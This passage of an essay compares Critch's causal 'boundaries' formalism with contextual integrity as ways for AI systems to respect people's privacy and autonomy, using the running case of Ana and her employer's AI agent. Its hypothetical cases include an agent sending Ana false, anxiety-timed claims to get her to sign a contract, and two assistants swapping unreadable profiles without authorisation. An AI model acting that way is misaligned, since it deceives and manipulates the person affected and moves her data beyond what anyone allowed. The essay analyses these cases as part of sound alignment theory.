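Chris Lakin does add it in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a simplified account of Critch's post. He writes that people want to affect the world intentionally, through their actions, and not by having others read their minds. This better describes what Ana would object to, but it loses some of the neutrality that made causal boundaries attractive, because deciding what she did on purpose requires a theory of her mind as well as a record of what influenced what.

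### The decision rule

Critch's last property is that a living system makes decisions that keep it going. He describes these with a *decision rule*,

r : V × A × P → Δ(V × A),

which takes the system's present interior, actions and perceptions and returns probabilities for its next interior and actions. Ana's rule might make it very likely that she changes the subject when a stranger asks about her health. The environment is not among the inputs, so a decision rule can describe her accurately only if the environment has no direct influence on what she thinks and does next.

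The *description error* measures how badly a rule predicts what the system really does. Among the options Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which counts the extra bits of surprise that someone suffers on average by predicting from the rule instead of the true probabilities. With this choice, a standard identity in information theory splits the average error at each step in two:

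average error of r = infiltration + misfit of r.

The misfit is the distance between r and the best prediction possible without seeing the environment. A better rule reduces the misfit, but no rule can reduce the error below the infiltration. Suppose a device picks "cheerful" or "gloomy" at random and imposes it on Ana's brain with a 90% success rate. Someone who cannot see the device's choice can do no better than fifty-fifty, and the error is at least 0.53 bits. Critch concludes as a corollary that if a rule describes a system perfectly at all times, there is no infiltration.

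A low description error does not imply good judgement. If Ana lost her savings at roulette in an entirely predictable way, the right rule would describe her without error. This is an advantage for an AI that respects boundaries, because it does not have to decide whether her choices are wise before leaving them alone.

A rule fits a system well over a period if the total error stays small. Infiltration must be low, and the system's own choices must not soon make the rule useless. A bacterium that swims into bleach follows its rule, but a moment later the rule no longer describes it. The definition is deliberately circular, since a living system is one whose decisions keep it describable as a maker of those decisions. Critch also defines a *situation rule*, which predicts the next perceptions and environment without using the viscera, and an organism survives only as long as both rules keep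 working. The situation rule works well when exfiltration is low and the surroundings remain hospitable, and he suggests that it could define an organism's niche.

Critch requires little of a decision rule beyond inputs and outputs, and it need not involve thinking or even optimising. This lets him apply the definition to cells and to humanity as a whole, but the definition may be too broad. A closed thermos flask also has an interior that its surroundings barely affect, and a simple rule predicts very well what happens inside. Friston's framework has a similar problem, as Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge when they note that it applies to coupled pendulums. An AI looking for boundaries to respect would need some other reason to care about Ana and not about the flask.

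### When a crossing becomes a violation

Critch uses the decision rule to separate crossings from violations. When the paramecia Alex and Bailey exchange DNA, there is no violation as long as Bailey's own rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open its membrane. If Alex instead pierced a closed membrane, the DNA would get in regardless of what Bailey's rule prescribed. Similarly, a nurse who draws Ana's blood after she has held out her arm commits no violation, but one who does it while Ana is asleep, without having asked, bypasses the process by which Ana would have decided.

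The test is worse at detecting pressure. Suppose the employer's agent repeats a bad offer forty times until Ana gives in. The offers reach her through her eyes and ears, so there is no infiltration. Her tiredness is part of her viscera, which her decision rule takes as an input. If she would always have given in at the fortieth offer, her rule operates perfectly throughout and the description error does not rise. The offers don't breach any norm of information flow either. To condemn them, Critch would need a further condition on the state in which a person decides, and the paramecia example doesn't provide one.

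Lakin's definition of a violation is much simpler. He treats the boundary as a single part, B, and pictures three parallel chains, one each for the person, the boundary and the environment. For example, light from a lamp acts on a person's eyes, which act on her brain, so the lamp never acts on her brain directly. Infiltration is any influence that skips the boundary's chain, and Lakin defines boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets".

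This approach is attractive because nobody has to work out Ana's decision rule. An AI could use a single quantity, measurable in principle, to determine what to avoid. Lakin once hypothesized that most or all active harm from AI amounts to a forceful violation of the causal separation between people and their environment. Murder would violate the physical boundary, and mind control the informational one. He later cut the hypothesis from the post as unnecessary.

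But without the decision rule, Lakin's definition does not account for consent. If Ana agrees to an injection, the drug still reaches her interior without passing through her perceptions. Under Lakin's definition this is a violation unless someone redraws the boundary so that the needle counts as a proper channel, whereas on Critch's account it is a crossing that need not be a violation. Lakin's definition also covers accidents. He mentions viruses in the air, which influence people in ways they cannot control, and describes this as leakage that people work to reduce. But a virus infiltrates Ana whether or not anyone released it on purpose, and it wrongs her only if somebody is responsible.

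The biggest difference concerns privacy, because Lakin's definition counts only infiltration as a violation, not exfiltration. He does not think exfiltration is harmless. He associates it with mind-reading, and expects that people who thought someone could predict them well would take evasive action. But an AI that followed his definition could scan everyone's thoughts without violating any boundaries. This fits badly with his later view that a person's boundary no longer holds once an observer can simulate her. Critch's pair of measures is a better starting point for informational boundaries because it at least includes exfiltration.

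A commenter on Lakin's post argued that even perfect protection against infiltration would not help much, because a superintelligent environment could do its damage through the official channels. It might do so without sending anything recognisably harmful. A person who tries to understand a hostile environment builds a mental model of it, and that model could mislead or take over her thinking. In the commenter's view, the practical protection is to live inside a sealed computation that accepts no input until one is ready for it. Lakin agreed with the criticism and hoped that a later proposal of his would answer it. Sealing oneself off in this way would prevent manipulation but would also block useful input, such as a doctor's advice.

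### A norm that living systems might converge on

Critch goes further and conjectures that when living systems of almost any kind form colonies, standard protocols for respecting one another's causal boundaries tend to emerge. Respect for boundaries would then be a *Schelling* concept, one that parties can settle on without prior agreement because each expects the others to find it salient. His reason is again that boundaries can be stated in widely shared terms. If he is right, an AI might come to respect human boundaries without sharing human tastes.

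Critch offers an analogy, not a proof. The Belmont Report, a US code of ethics for research on human subjects, requires scientists to respect their subjects' autonomy. Critch regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as a clear statement of how such an intelligence should treat people. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about what colonies of arbitrary living systems would do, because people wrote the code for an institution made up of people.

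A later post, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, tries to fill in the argument with game theory. Its main example is *angle shooting* in poker, where a player deceives the others to get information, for instance by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If a table tolerates this, honest players learn not to trust the others there and move to another table. Tables that keep the norm therefore attract players, much as groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In these games, each side gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. The post adds that respect for boundaries makes the world more predictable, which is what organisms seek according to Friston's theory.

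This is a reasonable account of how a norm might spread, but it doesn't establish Critch's conjecture. The argument relies on players who can leave. An AI far more powerful than the people around it would have little to fear from their leaving, and they might have nowhere else to go. The example also concerns a different sort of boundary. A fake bet reaches the other players through their eyes, so there is no infiltration, and whatever their faces reveal in response may well count as action, in which case there is no exfiltration either. The angle shooter breaks a rule of poker. The post concedes that some would call this a social boundary rather than a personal one, but replies that the difference isn't clear. The difference is fairly clear under Critch's definitions, and the example supports convergence on social norms better than on causal boundaries.

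A commenter on Critch's post questioned whether boundaries should come first. He compared them to cars, which are so good at getting people from place to place that someone might forget to get out. He also pointed out that two people locked in a tiny closet cannot maintain much personal space but still have to get along. He would therefore ask which boundaries are effective given the parties' situation and goals, rather than take the boundaries as given and ask how the parties can coordinate around them. Another reader especially liked two of his other examples, a baby who gradually gains boundaries and a dying person who gradually loses them, but did not consider boundaries to be things that people set or establish.

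## Whether causal structure fixes a single boundary

Critch's formulas for infiltration and exfiltration measure leaks through a boundary already drawn around Ana, but they don't specify where to draw it. If the world's causal structure determines the boundary, two AI systems built by rival firms could each work out the same one. Otherwise, somebody has to choose it, and the fixed-membrane conception depends more on human judgement than its advocates hoped.

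### Boundaries that multiply and move

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that there are too many Markov blankets for any one of them to be *the* boundary. Every cell in a person's body has one, and so does every bacterium in her gut. Jakob Hohwy had used blankets to place the edge of the mind at the sense organs and the spinal cord, but Clark would put it further out. He thinks a notebook that someone relies on for addresses can belong to her much as a web belongs to a spider. A blind person's cane helps set the limits of what she can sense while she uses it, and becomes one more object in the world when she loses it. In his view, no blanket is privileged in itself, and which one to emphasise depends on what one is trying to explain.

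Hohwy answers that tool use is temporary. A hunter and a gun may work as a unit for one shot, but over the long run the best candidate is the ordinary biological organism. Clark replies that the organism doesn't keep a single blanket either. Caterpillars turn into butterflies, and babies grow into adults with very different brains. A process that keeps rebuilding its own boundary persists through these changes.

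The rebuilding is compatible with Critch's view, which allows a boundary to move as long as the causal facts determine where it is at each moment. Clark even concedes that there will be a Markov blanket for a given explanatory interest at a given moment. The difficulty is that the blanket then depends on the explanatory interest as well as the causal facts. An AI couldn't avoid this difficulty by protecting every blanket, because the antibiotic that cures Ana destroys millions of bacteria with blankets of their own.

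Movement does cause trouble for Markov blankets if the model describes only physics and contains no organisms. Sam Eisenstat devised this argument, and Abram Demski published it. Suppose each variable describes one square metre of the clinic during one second. Ana, in the waiting room, will go left if the receptionist calls her name and right otherwise. A blanket is a fixed set of variables. If it encloses only the squares on the left, Ana may go right and end up outside it. If it encloses both sides, it always includes some empty floor as well. Observing where she goes doesn't help, because the blanket depends on the model's probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. One could add a variable for "Ana, wherever she is", but defining it requires already having a way to locate her.

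John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because a blanket can consist of variables like the temperature of Ana's skin, which no fixed square metre contains. He granted that the simplest set-up still doesn't indicate where the agent is. Demski then added a note to his post, conceding that he had needlessly assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. But he also pointed out that the wider notion loses the causal arrows Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs, since an arbitrary function of the physical state has none. One commenter proposed building a second, coarser causal model, in which every intervention corresponds to some intervention in the physical one.

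The objection does not refute Critch's definition, because his four parts need not be regions of space. But someone still has to specify the features that make up each part.

### Where the variables come from

Garrabrant makes this point more generally in *Boundaries vs Frames*. Drawing a boundary means sorting objects into inside and outside, so someone must already have described the world as a collection of objects. Garrabrant prefers to start from the set of all states the world could be in and ask how to *factor* it, or express every state as a combination of separate settings. There can be more than one way to factor the same set.

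For example, suppose Ana's mood is equally likely to be low or good this week and stays the same all week. The weather is bright nine days in ten, independently from day to day. One modeller describes each day by Ana's mood and the weather. Another describes it by her mood and whether her mood matches the weather (good with bright, low with dull). Both descriptions are complete, since either can be worked out from the other. Both modellers draw the boundary around her mood and treat the remaining variable as the environment.

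The two modellers describe the same week but find different amounts of exfiltration. The first finds none, because Ana's mood doesn't help predict tomorrow's weather. The second finds 0.21 bits a day, because someone who knows whether today was a match can predict tomorrow's match better by also learning her mood.

Hardly anyone would choose the second description, and for ordinary bodies physics suggests better variables. Garrabrant expects physics to help less with genes, memes and algorithms, or with an organism that its environment is predicting. Ana would be such an organism once her employer's agent had a good enough model of her. Garrabrant had hoped to find one true factorisation underlying all the others, but by the time of the post he no longer expected things to be so simple.

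Critch largely agreed, asking only to keep the word "boundary" for both kinds of division. He wants his concept to cover social boundaries too, and claims that these are often Markov blankets in a more abstract space. This widens the theory considerably but makes the choice of variables matter more, because social boundaries can't be identified from the arrangement of atoms.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a related objection against Friston. They call blankets in a model *Pearl blankets* and supposed blankets in the world *Friston blankets*. In Friston's simulation of particles in a fluid, the blanket appeared only after he labelled the eight most densely connected nodes as internal. The same procedure yields a different blanket if a different node is labelled as internal. Friston also counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation.

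Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that a correct Markov blanket can include things outside the body. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, and neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. The patient's brain can also send those neurons a command. The hammer is therefore in the Markov blanket of the command, just as the train delay was in that of Ana's mood. Adding detail doesn't settle where the boundary is, because the hammer acts on a tendon, which acts on a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and there is always some cause still closer to the neurons.

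Bruineberg and colleagues argue that many blankets can be ruled out, because scientists normally prefer the model that accounts for the data most economically. But the data depend on the instrument. A brain scanner that measures activity in small blocks of tissue can't reveal the boundary of a single neuron. They find a more hopeful reading in Clark, on which a blanket in a good model indicates that some boundary in the world is responsible for it. That seems right, and it is enough to make boundaries discoverable, but not to establish which one an AI should respect.

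### Systems that have no blanket

We have so far assumed that at least one blanket exists. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that blankets are highly unusual in living systems. Pearl defined them for networks whose arrows never form a loop, but an organism acts on surroundings that act back on it, so influence keeps circulating. The two sides can then share information from past interactions, as Ana and her doctor do when both remember a conversation.

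Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, tested this on two small systems whose interiors don't interact directly with their exteriors. One was a pair of Lorenz systems, sets of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, joined through one variable each. Friston and colleagues had found a blanket there by approximating the statistics with a bell curve. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without that approximation and found that the two interiors remained dependent even with the linking variables held fixed. The other system was an Ising model, a network of six units that each flip between two states. The network had a perfect blanket when its units influenced one another symmetrically, but with asymmetric influences the blanket failed, and failed by more the further the network was from equilibrium.

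Friston had dismissed the group's earlier results because they concerned linear systems, which describe living things poorly. Both of these systems are nonlinear. Conor Heins, a co-author of this study, had suggested with Lancelot Da Costa that blankets may reappear in systems with very many variables that interact only locally. Heins and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't test this with six variables.

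The result damages Friston's older formulation, but Critch's much less. If one Lorenz system is the organism, its two hidden variables are the viscera, its linking variable is the active boundary, and the other system's linking variable is the passive boundary. The equations then contain only the influences that Critch permits. If the simulation advances in short steps, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, even though there is no blanket in Friston's sense, because Critch counts only what crosses during a step, not what the two sides already share.

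### Looking for boundaries in data

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) also defines a boundary by what happens from one step to the next. It starts with two records over time, one of Ana and one of everything else. It groups Ana's possible pasts together if they lead to the same predictions about the next step outside, whatever the outside's own past. The group containing her actual past is the active part of the blanket, because it preserves exactly the differences in her that affect what happens outside. Grouping the outside's pasts by what they predict about Ana gives the sensory part.

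Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system in two has exactly one causal blanket. The modeller has to supply the division, so the theorem alone does not fix a single boundary. Separating Ana from the rest of the world gives a unique causal blanket. So does separating Ana and her phone from the rest of the world, or Ana's left arm and the clinic's kettle from the rest of the world. The paper illustrates the method with a set of equations and does not run it on data.

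They do offer a way to rank divisions. If the next steps of the two sides are still correlated once both pasts are known, the blanket doesn't capture all the dependence between them, and a description in terms of perception and action fits less well. This might count against the arm and the kettle. It wouldn't count against the closed thermos flask, because its inside and outside hardly interact.

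Experiments can distinguish agents from objects such as the flask. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't adjust when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

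Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithms can recover from such experiments which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. They demonstrate this on small causal models, not on recordings of real organisms. The modeller must specify the variables and how to measure and change each one, and must also separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from *mechanism* variables, such as the rule it follows in choosing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this last requirement, because the algorithm finds an agent in a model that includes the mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them.

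Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history the model covers. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The method is also awkward to use for protecting people. To find out where Ana's decisions are made, an AI would have to interfere with her circumstances and watch how she responds before it knew which kinds of interference to avoid.

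Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that can track a moving agent. It relabels small components from moment to moment as part of an object's interior, boundary or surroundings, so it can follow an object that travels or exchanges matter with its environment. Their tests included a burning fuse, where the flame persists although the burning part of the fuse keeps changing. The method handles Eisenstat's example very well, but the modeller still chooses which components to measure and what form of model to fit. Beck and Ramstead also define types of object by the statistics of their blankets over time, and note that this makes the definition specific to an environment. The same creature could count as a different type in a different habitat.

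The most direct attempt to find agents in unlabelled data is Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025). His program discards variables that hardly change and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group is shielded from everything outside it, up to a tolerated leak ε. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Zarncke includes the tolerance because every real boundary leaks and an agent with a perfect boundary could never learn anything.

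Zarncke ran the program on simulated agents that followed simple rules in a shared environment. When the agents used the same resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. It would also treat a row of solar panels as a single agent, because they all respond to the sun in the same way. Variables that rarely changed were easy to misclassify, and an overlooked common cause could hide a boundary. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

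### Ana's skin, her phone and her household

A calculation shows how much the tolerated leak can matter. Each evening Ana either stays in or goes out, with equal probability. Suppose her phone, her partner and her employer's agent track her plans by routes that the model doesn't count as her perceptions or actions. The phone's prediction is right 99% of the time, her partner's 90% and the agent's 60%. These predictions share 0.92, 0.53 and 0.03 bits of information with her plan, respectively.

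A crude version of Zarncke's rule would merge with Ana anything that shares more than ε with her. With ε at 0.95 bits, the boundary is her skin. At 0.6 bits it also includes her phone, and at 0.1 bits it includes her partner and so surrounds the household. At 0.01 bits it includes the employer's agent too. This last result is perverse because, under this rule, the better an outsider can spy on Ana, the stronger the case for counting the outsider as part of her.

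The boundary a modeller finds also depends on the timescale and variables they choose. From one second to the next, Ana's body does much that her partner's doesn't, but over a year the two may move house, save money and fall ill together. A modeller will find two people in records of their body temperatures, but may find only a household in records of payments from their joint account.

The choice changes which flows cross a boundary:

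| Flow | Skin | Skin and phone | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device reads Ana's thoughts from her brain and sends them to her employer | leak | leak | leak |
| An app copies an unsent note from her phone's memory to a company's server | already outside | leak | leak |
| Her partner copies the same note to the family computer | already outside | leak | stays inside |
| Her partner tells her employer that she has been low | already outside | already outside | leaves through speech, so no leak |

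All three boundaries give the same result for the brain-reading device but not for the unsent note, which is the kind of case an AI agent is more likely to encounter.

Kenton and colleagues' test finds several agents in Ana's case, some of them inside others, as Clark would expect, so it doesn't single out the skin as the boundary. Ana passes the test because she changes her plans if the last bus stops running. An ordinary phone calendar doesn't pass, because it changes only when she edits it, but an AI agent on the phone might rearrange the evening by itself, and then the phone passes too. Her partner also adapts, and so does the household, which may decide to buy a car.

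### Relative to a model, or to norms?

None of this makes the boundary relative to social norms. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the surveyor's ruler, because a shorter ruler follows more of the inlets, but it doesn't depend on who has the right to fish there. Two surveyors who use the same ruler should get the same length even if they disagree about fishing rights.

Ana's boundary is similar. Suppose her town comes to believe that employers are entitled to read their employees' phones, but nobody acts on the belief yet. Under contextual integrity, the norms governing the phone may already have changed. A modeller who keeps the same variables, time step and tolerated leak will still draw the boundary where it was. If employers then start reading the phones, the boundary may move, because this adds new influences. The norm affects the calculation only through such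 effects. Two modellers can also draw different boundaries while the town's norms stay the same, if they choose different time steps.

So the strong form of the fixed-membrane conception, on which the world alone determines one boundary around each person, is false. A weaker form is still defensible, on which the world determines the boundary once someone has chosen the variables, the scale and the tolerance. This weaker form is useful because it means Ana's employer couldn't move her boundary just by persuading people that reading her phone is normal.

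An employer that wanted Ana's notes could try to influence the choice of model, though. It would favour the boundary at her skin, which leaves her phone outside. Good prediction is a reason to prefer some models to others, but models of Ana, of Ana with her phone and of the household may all predict well, each at its own scale. Choosing between them to protect Ana means deciding what is worth protecting, and norms are one obvious way to decide that.

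## Cases where the two conceptions disagree

The result of a fixed-membrane calculation depends on where the boundary is drawn, so a fair comparison has to fix it in advance. In all five cases, the boundary is at Ana's skin, the time steps are short, and the active boundary contains her speech and visible movements but not the electrical activity of her brain. Under Nissenbaum's procedure, a flow can conform to the norms, breach one, or be covered by none.

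### The clinic tells her employer

Suppose the employer's agent asks why Ana is away so often, and the clinic's agent replies that she has depression. The reply breaches the norm of medical confidentiality and also conflicts with the purposes of health care.

Critch's formula gives a different result. Let D be whether Ana is depressed, and let M′ be the message that reaches the employer at the next time step. The clinic's record of D is already part of the environment, E. The exfiltration in that step is

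I(M′ ; D | A, P, E) = H(M′ | A, P, E) − H(M′ | D, A, P, E) = 0 − 0 = 0.

Both terms are zero because the agent copies the record, so anyone who knows the environment can predict the message with certainty. If the agent garbles one reply in ten at random, both terms rise to 0.47 bits and still cancel. There was also no leak when Ana confided in her doctor, because the information left her through speech.

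The employer has learned something, but the formula conditions on the whole environment, including the clinic's files, not just on what the employer knew.

The fixed-membrane conception also doesn't distinguish good disclosures from bad ones. In *Brain Data in Context*, Susser and Cabrera (2023) compare a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion with one who gossips about the same patient at a dinner party. Few patients would mind the consultation, but patients would rightly be outraged by the gossip. Exfiltration from the patient is zero in both cases, because the doctor already has the information.

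Someone who favours membranes could draw a wider one around Ana and the clinic together, so that a hacker copying her record from the clinic's disk would count as exfiltration. But this would not protect Ana from betrayal by someone inside the membrane. The agent's reply would now be an action of the larger system, so exfiltration would still be zero.

A more promising defence is that Ana's boundary protects only her power to decide what information leaves her, and she did decide to tell her doctor. The clinic then broke a promise, which is wrong for reasons unrelated to boundaries. This defence is coherent, but it leaves most of what an AI agent does with personal data outside the boundary's protection, because it happens after the data have left the person.

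### A scanner at the border

Ana flies to a country where border officers put a headset on every traveller. An officer shows her a photograph of the leader of a banned protest movement, and the headset detects from her brain's electrical response whether she recognises him. Susser and Cabrera report that developers of "brain fingerprinting" claim to be able to do this, and that litigants in the United States and India have already submitted lie-detection results from brain scans as evidence. They are sceptical of the technology, but this example assumes that it works 90% of the time.

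The photograph reaches Ana through her eyes, so there is no infiltration. The officer gets information about whether she recognizes the face even though she says nothing and keeps still, so there is exfiltration. If she has a 50% chance of knowing each face, each photograph leaks 0.53 bits, and twenty unrelated photographs leak about 10.6 bits.

This verdict depends on leaving brain activity out of the active boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* points out that people's brain waves already spread into the fields around them. A government that wanted to defend the headset could classify those waves as "actions" because Ana's viscera control them, and the calculation would then show no leak, as with her pulse.

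Whether the scan violates contextual integrity depends on how long the headsets have been in use. If they are new, Susser and Cabrera would say that no norms yet govern the circulation of brain data, so the scan has to be judged directly by whether it harms people and fits the purposes of the context. It would probably fail, because searching travellers for political sympathies does little for border security and gives them reason to avoid politics. But if officers have used headsets for thirty years and everyone expects it, the scan conforms to local norms and is not evaluated further.

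Contextual integrity protects thoughts better in a hospital than at a border. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, imagine a doctor who can read patients' minds. Under the theory, this raises a concern because it brings a new type of information into health care, where patients normally choose what to disclose. Border control has no such convention, since officers open suitcases without the owner's consent. The protection of Ana's thoughts therefore depends on where she is.

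In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to *mental privacy*, which would protect the information that brain-reading devices record about a person. Advocates of such rights argue mainly that brain data reveal unusually intimate things, that people have little conscious control over the data, and that nobody can foresee what others will later infer from the data.

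Susser and Cabrera reply that all of this is equally true of ordinary digital tracking. Advertisers also claim to find hidden desires in browsing records. Much behaviour is habitual, and in practice people find it harder to hide than their brain activity, which others can record only with special equipment. The later uses of any personal data are uncertain once the data are combined with other data. They also distinguish reading a brain from reading a mind, because neural recordings reveal little until they are linked to behaviour or other measurements. They conclude that brain data need strong protection but not a separate right, which might divert effort from privacy law in general.

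These arguments are persuasive about how much an observer can learn, but less so about how much control the observed person has. Ana can hide her politics from people who watch her behaviour by staying away from rallies and keeping quiet. That may be a great sacrifice, but it is possible. Discretion would not protect her from a brain-reading headset that worked on unwilling subjects. Brain decoders of the early 2020s were far from this. They typically needed hours of training with a cooperative subject, who could defeat them by thinking of something else. Still, the two cases differ in principle in whether the information reaches the observer through Ana's behaviour or directly from her brain. Critch's measure captures this difference, while a list of revealing data types does not.

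*Privacy Protections in and across Contexts* (Goering, Beck and colleagues, 2024), a reply to Susser and Cabrera, also argues that privacy needs more than contextual integrity. Some legislators have started to set norms. According to Tech Policy Press, Chile amended its constitution to protect mental privacy in 2021, Colorado passed a law on neural data in 2024, and California's legislature voted to classify neural data as sensitive. Contextual integrity can use such norms where they exist. But the country with the headsets may well legislate in the opposite direction, so of the five cases, the border case gives the fixed-membrane conception the most support.

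### A diagnosis from public behaviour

Suppose that nobody scans Ana and the clinic discloses nothing. The employer's agent notices that she answers messages later than she used to, writes less, skips lunch with colleagues, walks more slowly through the lobby and has stopped posting on her public page. Suppose also that each of these signs is three times as likely in someone with depression as in someone without it, independently of the others. If one in ten employees is depressed, the five signs together raise the probability that Ana is depressed from 10% to 96%.

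Exfiltration is zero throughout, because everything the agent used left Ana through her behaviour. Under contextual integrity there is a breach, because a manager's permission to notice late replies does not cover a diagnosis inferred from them. If a friend of Ana's reached the same conclusion from the same signs, there would be no breach. Susser and Cabrera regard this everyday "mind reading" as morally unproblematic and part of being a person. Elsewhere, they argue that people have little control over what their online behaviour reveals. They give the example of Facebook tools that, according to leaked documents, could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed".

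The fixed-membrane verdict has some merit. People can't help drawing conclusions about one another, and it would be strange if Ana's colleagues wronged her by being observant. A ban on inferring mental states would also stop the clinic's agent from noticing that a patient's messages suggest she is in danger.

But the zero is misleading, because mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract what the data contain. Publishing the product of two large primes leaves no uncertainty, in bits, about which primes they were, but finding them may be practically impossible. Similarly, Ana's behaviour was visible before any software could combine the signs. Register and colleagues expect AI agents to become better than people at noticing small physiological changes and inferring what is left unsaid. They borrow the term *epistemic privilege* for the advantage of knowing more about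 oneself than others do. Ana loses this advantage if an AI can infer what she knows about herself, even if no new information leaves her.

Narrowing the active boundary to deliberate acts would not solve the problem. Ana doesn't intend to walk slowly, so her walk would count as a leak, and both the employer's agent and her friend would be exploiting it. Critch's measure gives the same result for the friend and the employer however the walk is classified, because the difference between them lies in their relationships to Ana.

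### Messages that change her mind

The employer wants Ana to accept a worse contract. Its agent has worked out that she is most anxious late at night, so it messages her at 11 p.m. claiming that the offer ends at midnight and that most of her colleagues have already signed. Neither claim is true, but Ana signs.

The profiling can count as a violation of contextual integrity, since the employer should not have been inferring when Ana is anxious. But if the agent sends the same message to everyone at eleven and has no information about Ana in particular, no personal information about her has moved improperly, and the message works on her just as well.

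There is no infiltration either, because the message reaches her through her eyes. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* says that low infiltration indicates that nothing has pierced the membrane, but it also asks for examples of harm to an agent's safety that involve no piercing, and the midnight message seems to be one.

Neither conception can forbid all influence, because advice and argument arrive through the same channel as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. The question is whether Critch's decision rule can distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

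It can't in its general form, because a rule that makes her sign under pressure late at night predicts her perfectly. But *«Boundaries», Part 3a* also lets the modeller choose the rule from a limited family. Under one of Critch's example rules, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then picks at random among options that nearly maximise expected utility.

Suppose a rule of this kind, which is aware that employers bluff about deadlines, gives Ana a 5% chance of signing such a poor contract, whereas the message raises the true chance to 80%. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure, the description error for this choice is

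0.8 log₂(0.8 / 0.05) + 0.2 log₂(0.2 / 0.95) ≈ 3.20 − 0.45 = 2.75 bits.

Since infiltration is zero, all of this is misfit. The limited rule does detect that something odd has happened. It would also treat a good argument differently, because real evidence would raise the rule's prediction.

This measure also counts influence that seems harmless. Suppose a friend's pep talk, with no new information in it, gives Ana the courage to apply for a job she wants. If the rule gave her a 5% chance of applying and the talk raised it to 80%, the error is again 2.75 bits. To treat the two cases differently, the modeller has to decide which departures from the rule are good for her or which she would endorse. Even that may not be enough, because the encyclopedia suggests that making someone feel guilty about preferring a course of action may not be manipulative if the action is seriously immoral, and measuring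 how well a rule predicts her behaviour can't establish whether it is.

Critch also requires a rule to stay accurate over time. This requirement catches messages that destroy a person's ability to make decisions, such as ones that drive her to suicide, but not the contract, because Ana is as capable of making decisions the next morning as she was before.

In a reply to a reader, linked from *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple tries a different standard, which compares a message with typical human interaction. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, but a stimulus far outside the normal range might. Exploiting a person's existing tendencies doesn't count as piercing a boundary, so the midnight message probably wouldn't either. He calls advertising a weak point of the boundary idea and wants extra safeguards against psychological harm, perhaps including a ban on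 autonomous superhuman systems communicating with people at all. Another reader answered that such a ban is probably unrealistic because rival powers already use such systems against one another.

The idea of *cognitive liberty* covers both this case and the scanner. Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy* explains that proponents want to protect people from anyone monitoring or manipulating their mental processes without consent. This describes what Ana stands to lose, but someone must still decide which messages count as manipulation.

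### Two agents and a new kind of record

Ana also has a phone assistant that arranges her shifts with the employer's agent. To speed up later bookings, the two programs start exchanging "availability profiles". Each profile is a string of several hundred numbers, computed from calendars, messages and sleep data, and no human can read it. Nobody has told the programs whether to do this.

The exchange takes place outside Ana's skin, so exfiltration is zero. If the boundary is extended to include her phone, the assistant's transmission still isn't exfiltration, because it counts as an action of Ana and her phone together.

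Under contextual integrity, no existing norm covers the exchange. Register and colleagues explain that such gaps are likely because AI agents can be new kinds of senders and receivers, collect new types of information and follow new transmission rules. In the theory, these changes are reasons for evaluation, so a missing norm is not permission. But a committee could take months to evaluate messages that the programs exchange in milliseconds.

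Some exchanges might well pass an evaluation. Register and colleagues suggest that personal assistants could negotiate when and where two people should meet without later revealing anything sensitive to either of them. They also warn that an assistant could damage the relationship between the two people by disclosing too much to the other person's assistant. Counting bits can help here, even though exfiltration is no use. Naming one of forty working hours that suits both sides conveys at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, while a profile of several hundred numbers can convey thousands. If both methods produce a workable rota, sharing the profile is hard to justify.

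It is less clear whether the profile wrongs Ana if no human ever understands it. Register and colleagues distinguish *weak access*, in which a system merely acquires personal information, from *strong access*, in which somebody perceives or understands it. Weak access can still hurt people, for example when an algorithm rejects a job application without human involvement. They find it plausible that either understanding or consciousness is enough for strong access, and leave open whether AI agents will have such access. If the employer's agent uses the profile to deny Ana a promotion, she has a complaint whether or not the agent has strong access, but before then her complaint is mostly about risk.

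### Neither necessary nor sufficient

These cases suggest an argument that neither a broken norm nor a causal crossing is necessary or sufficient for a wrong:

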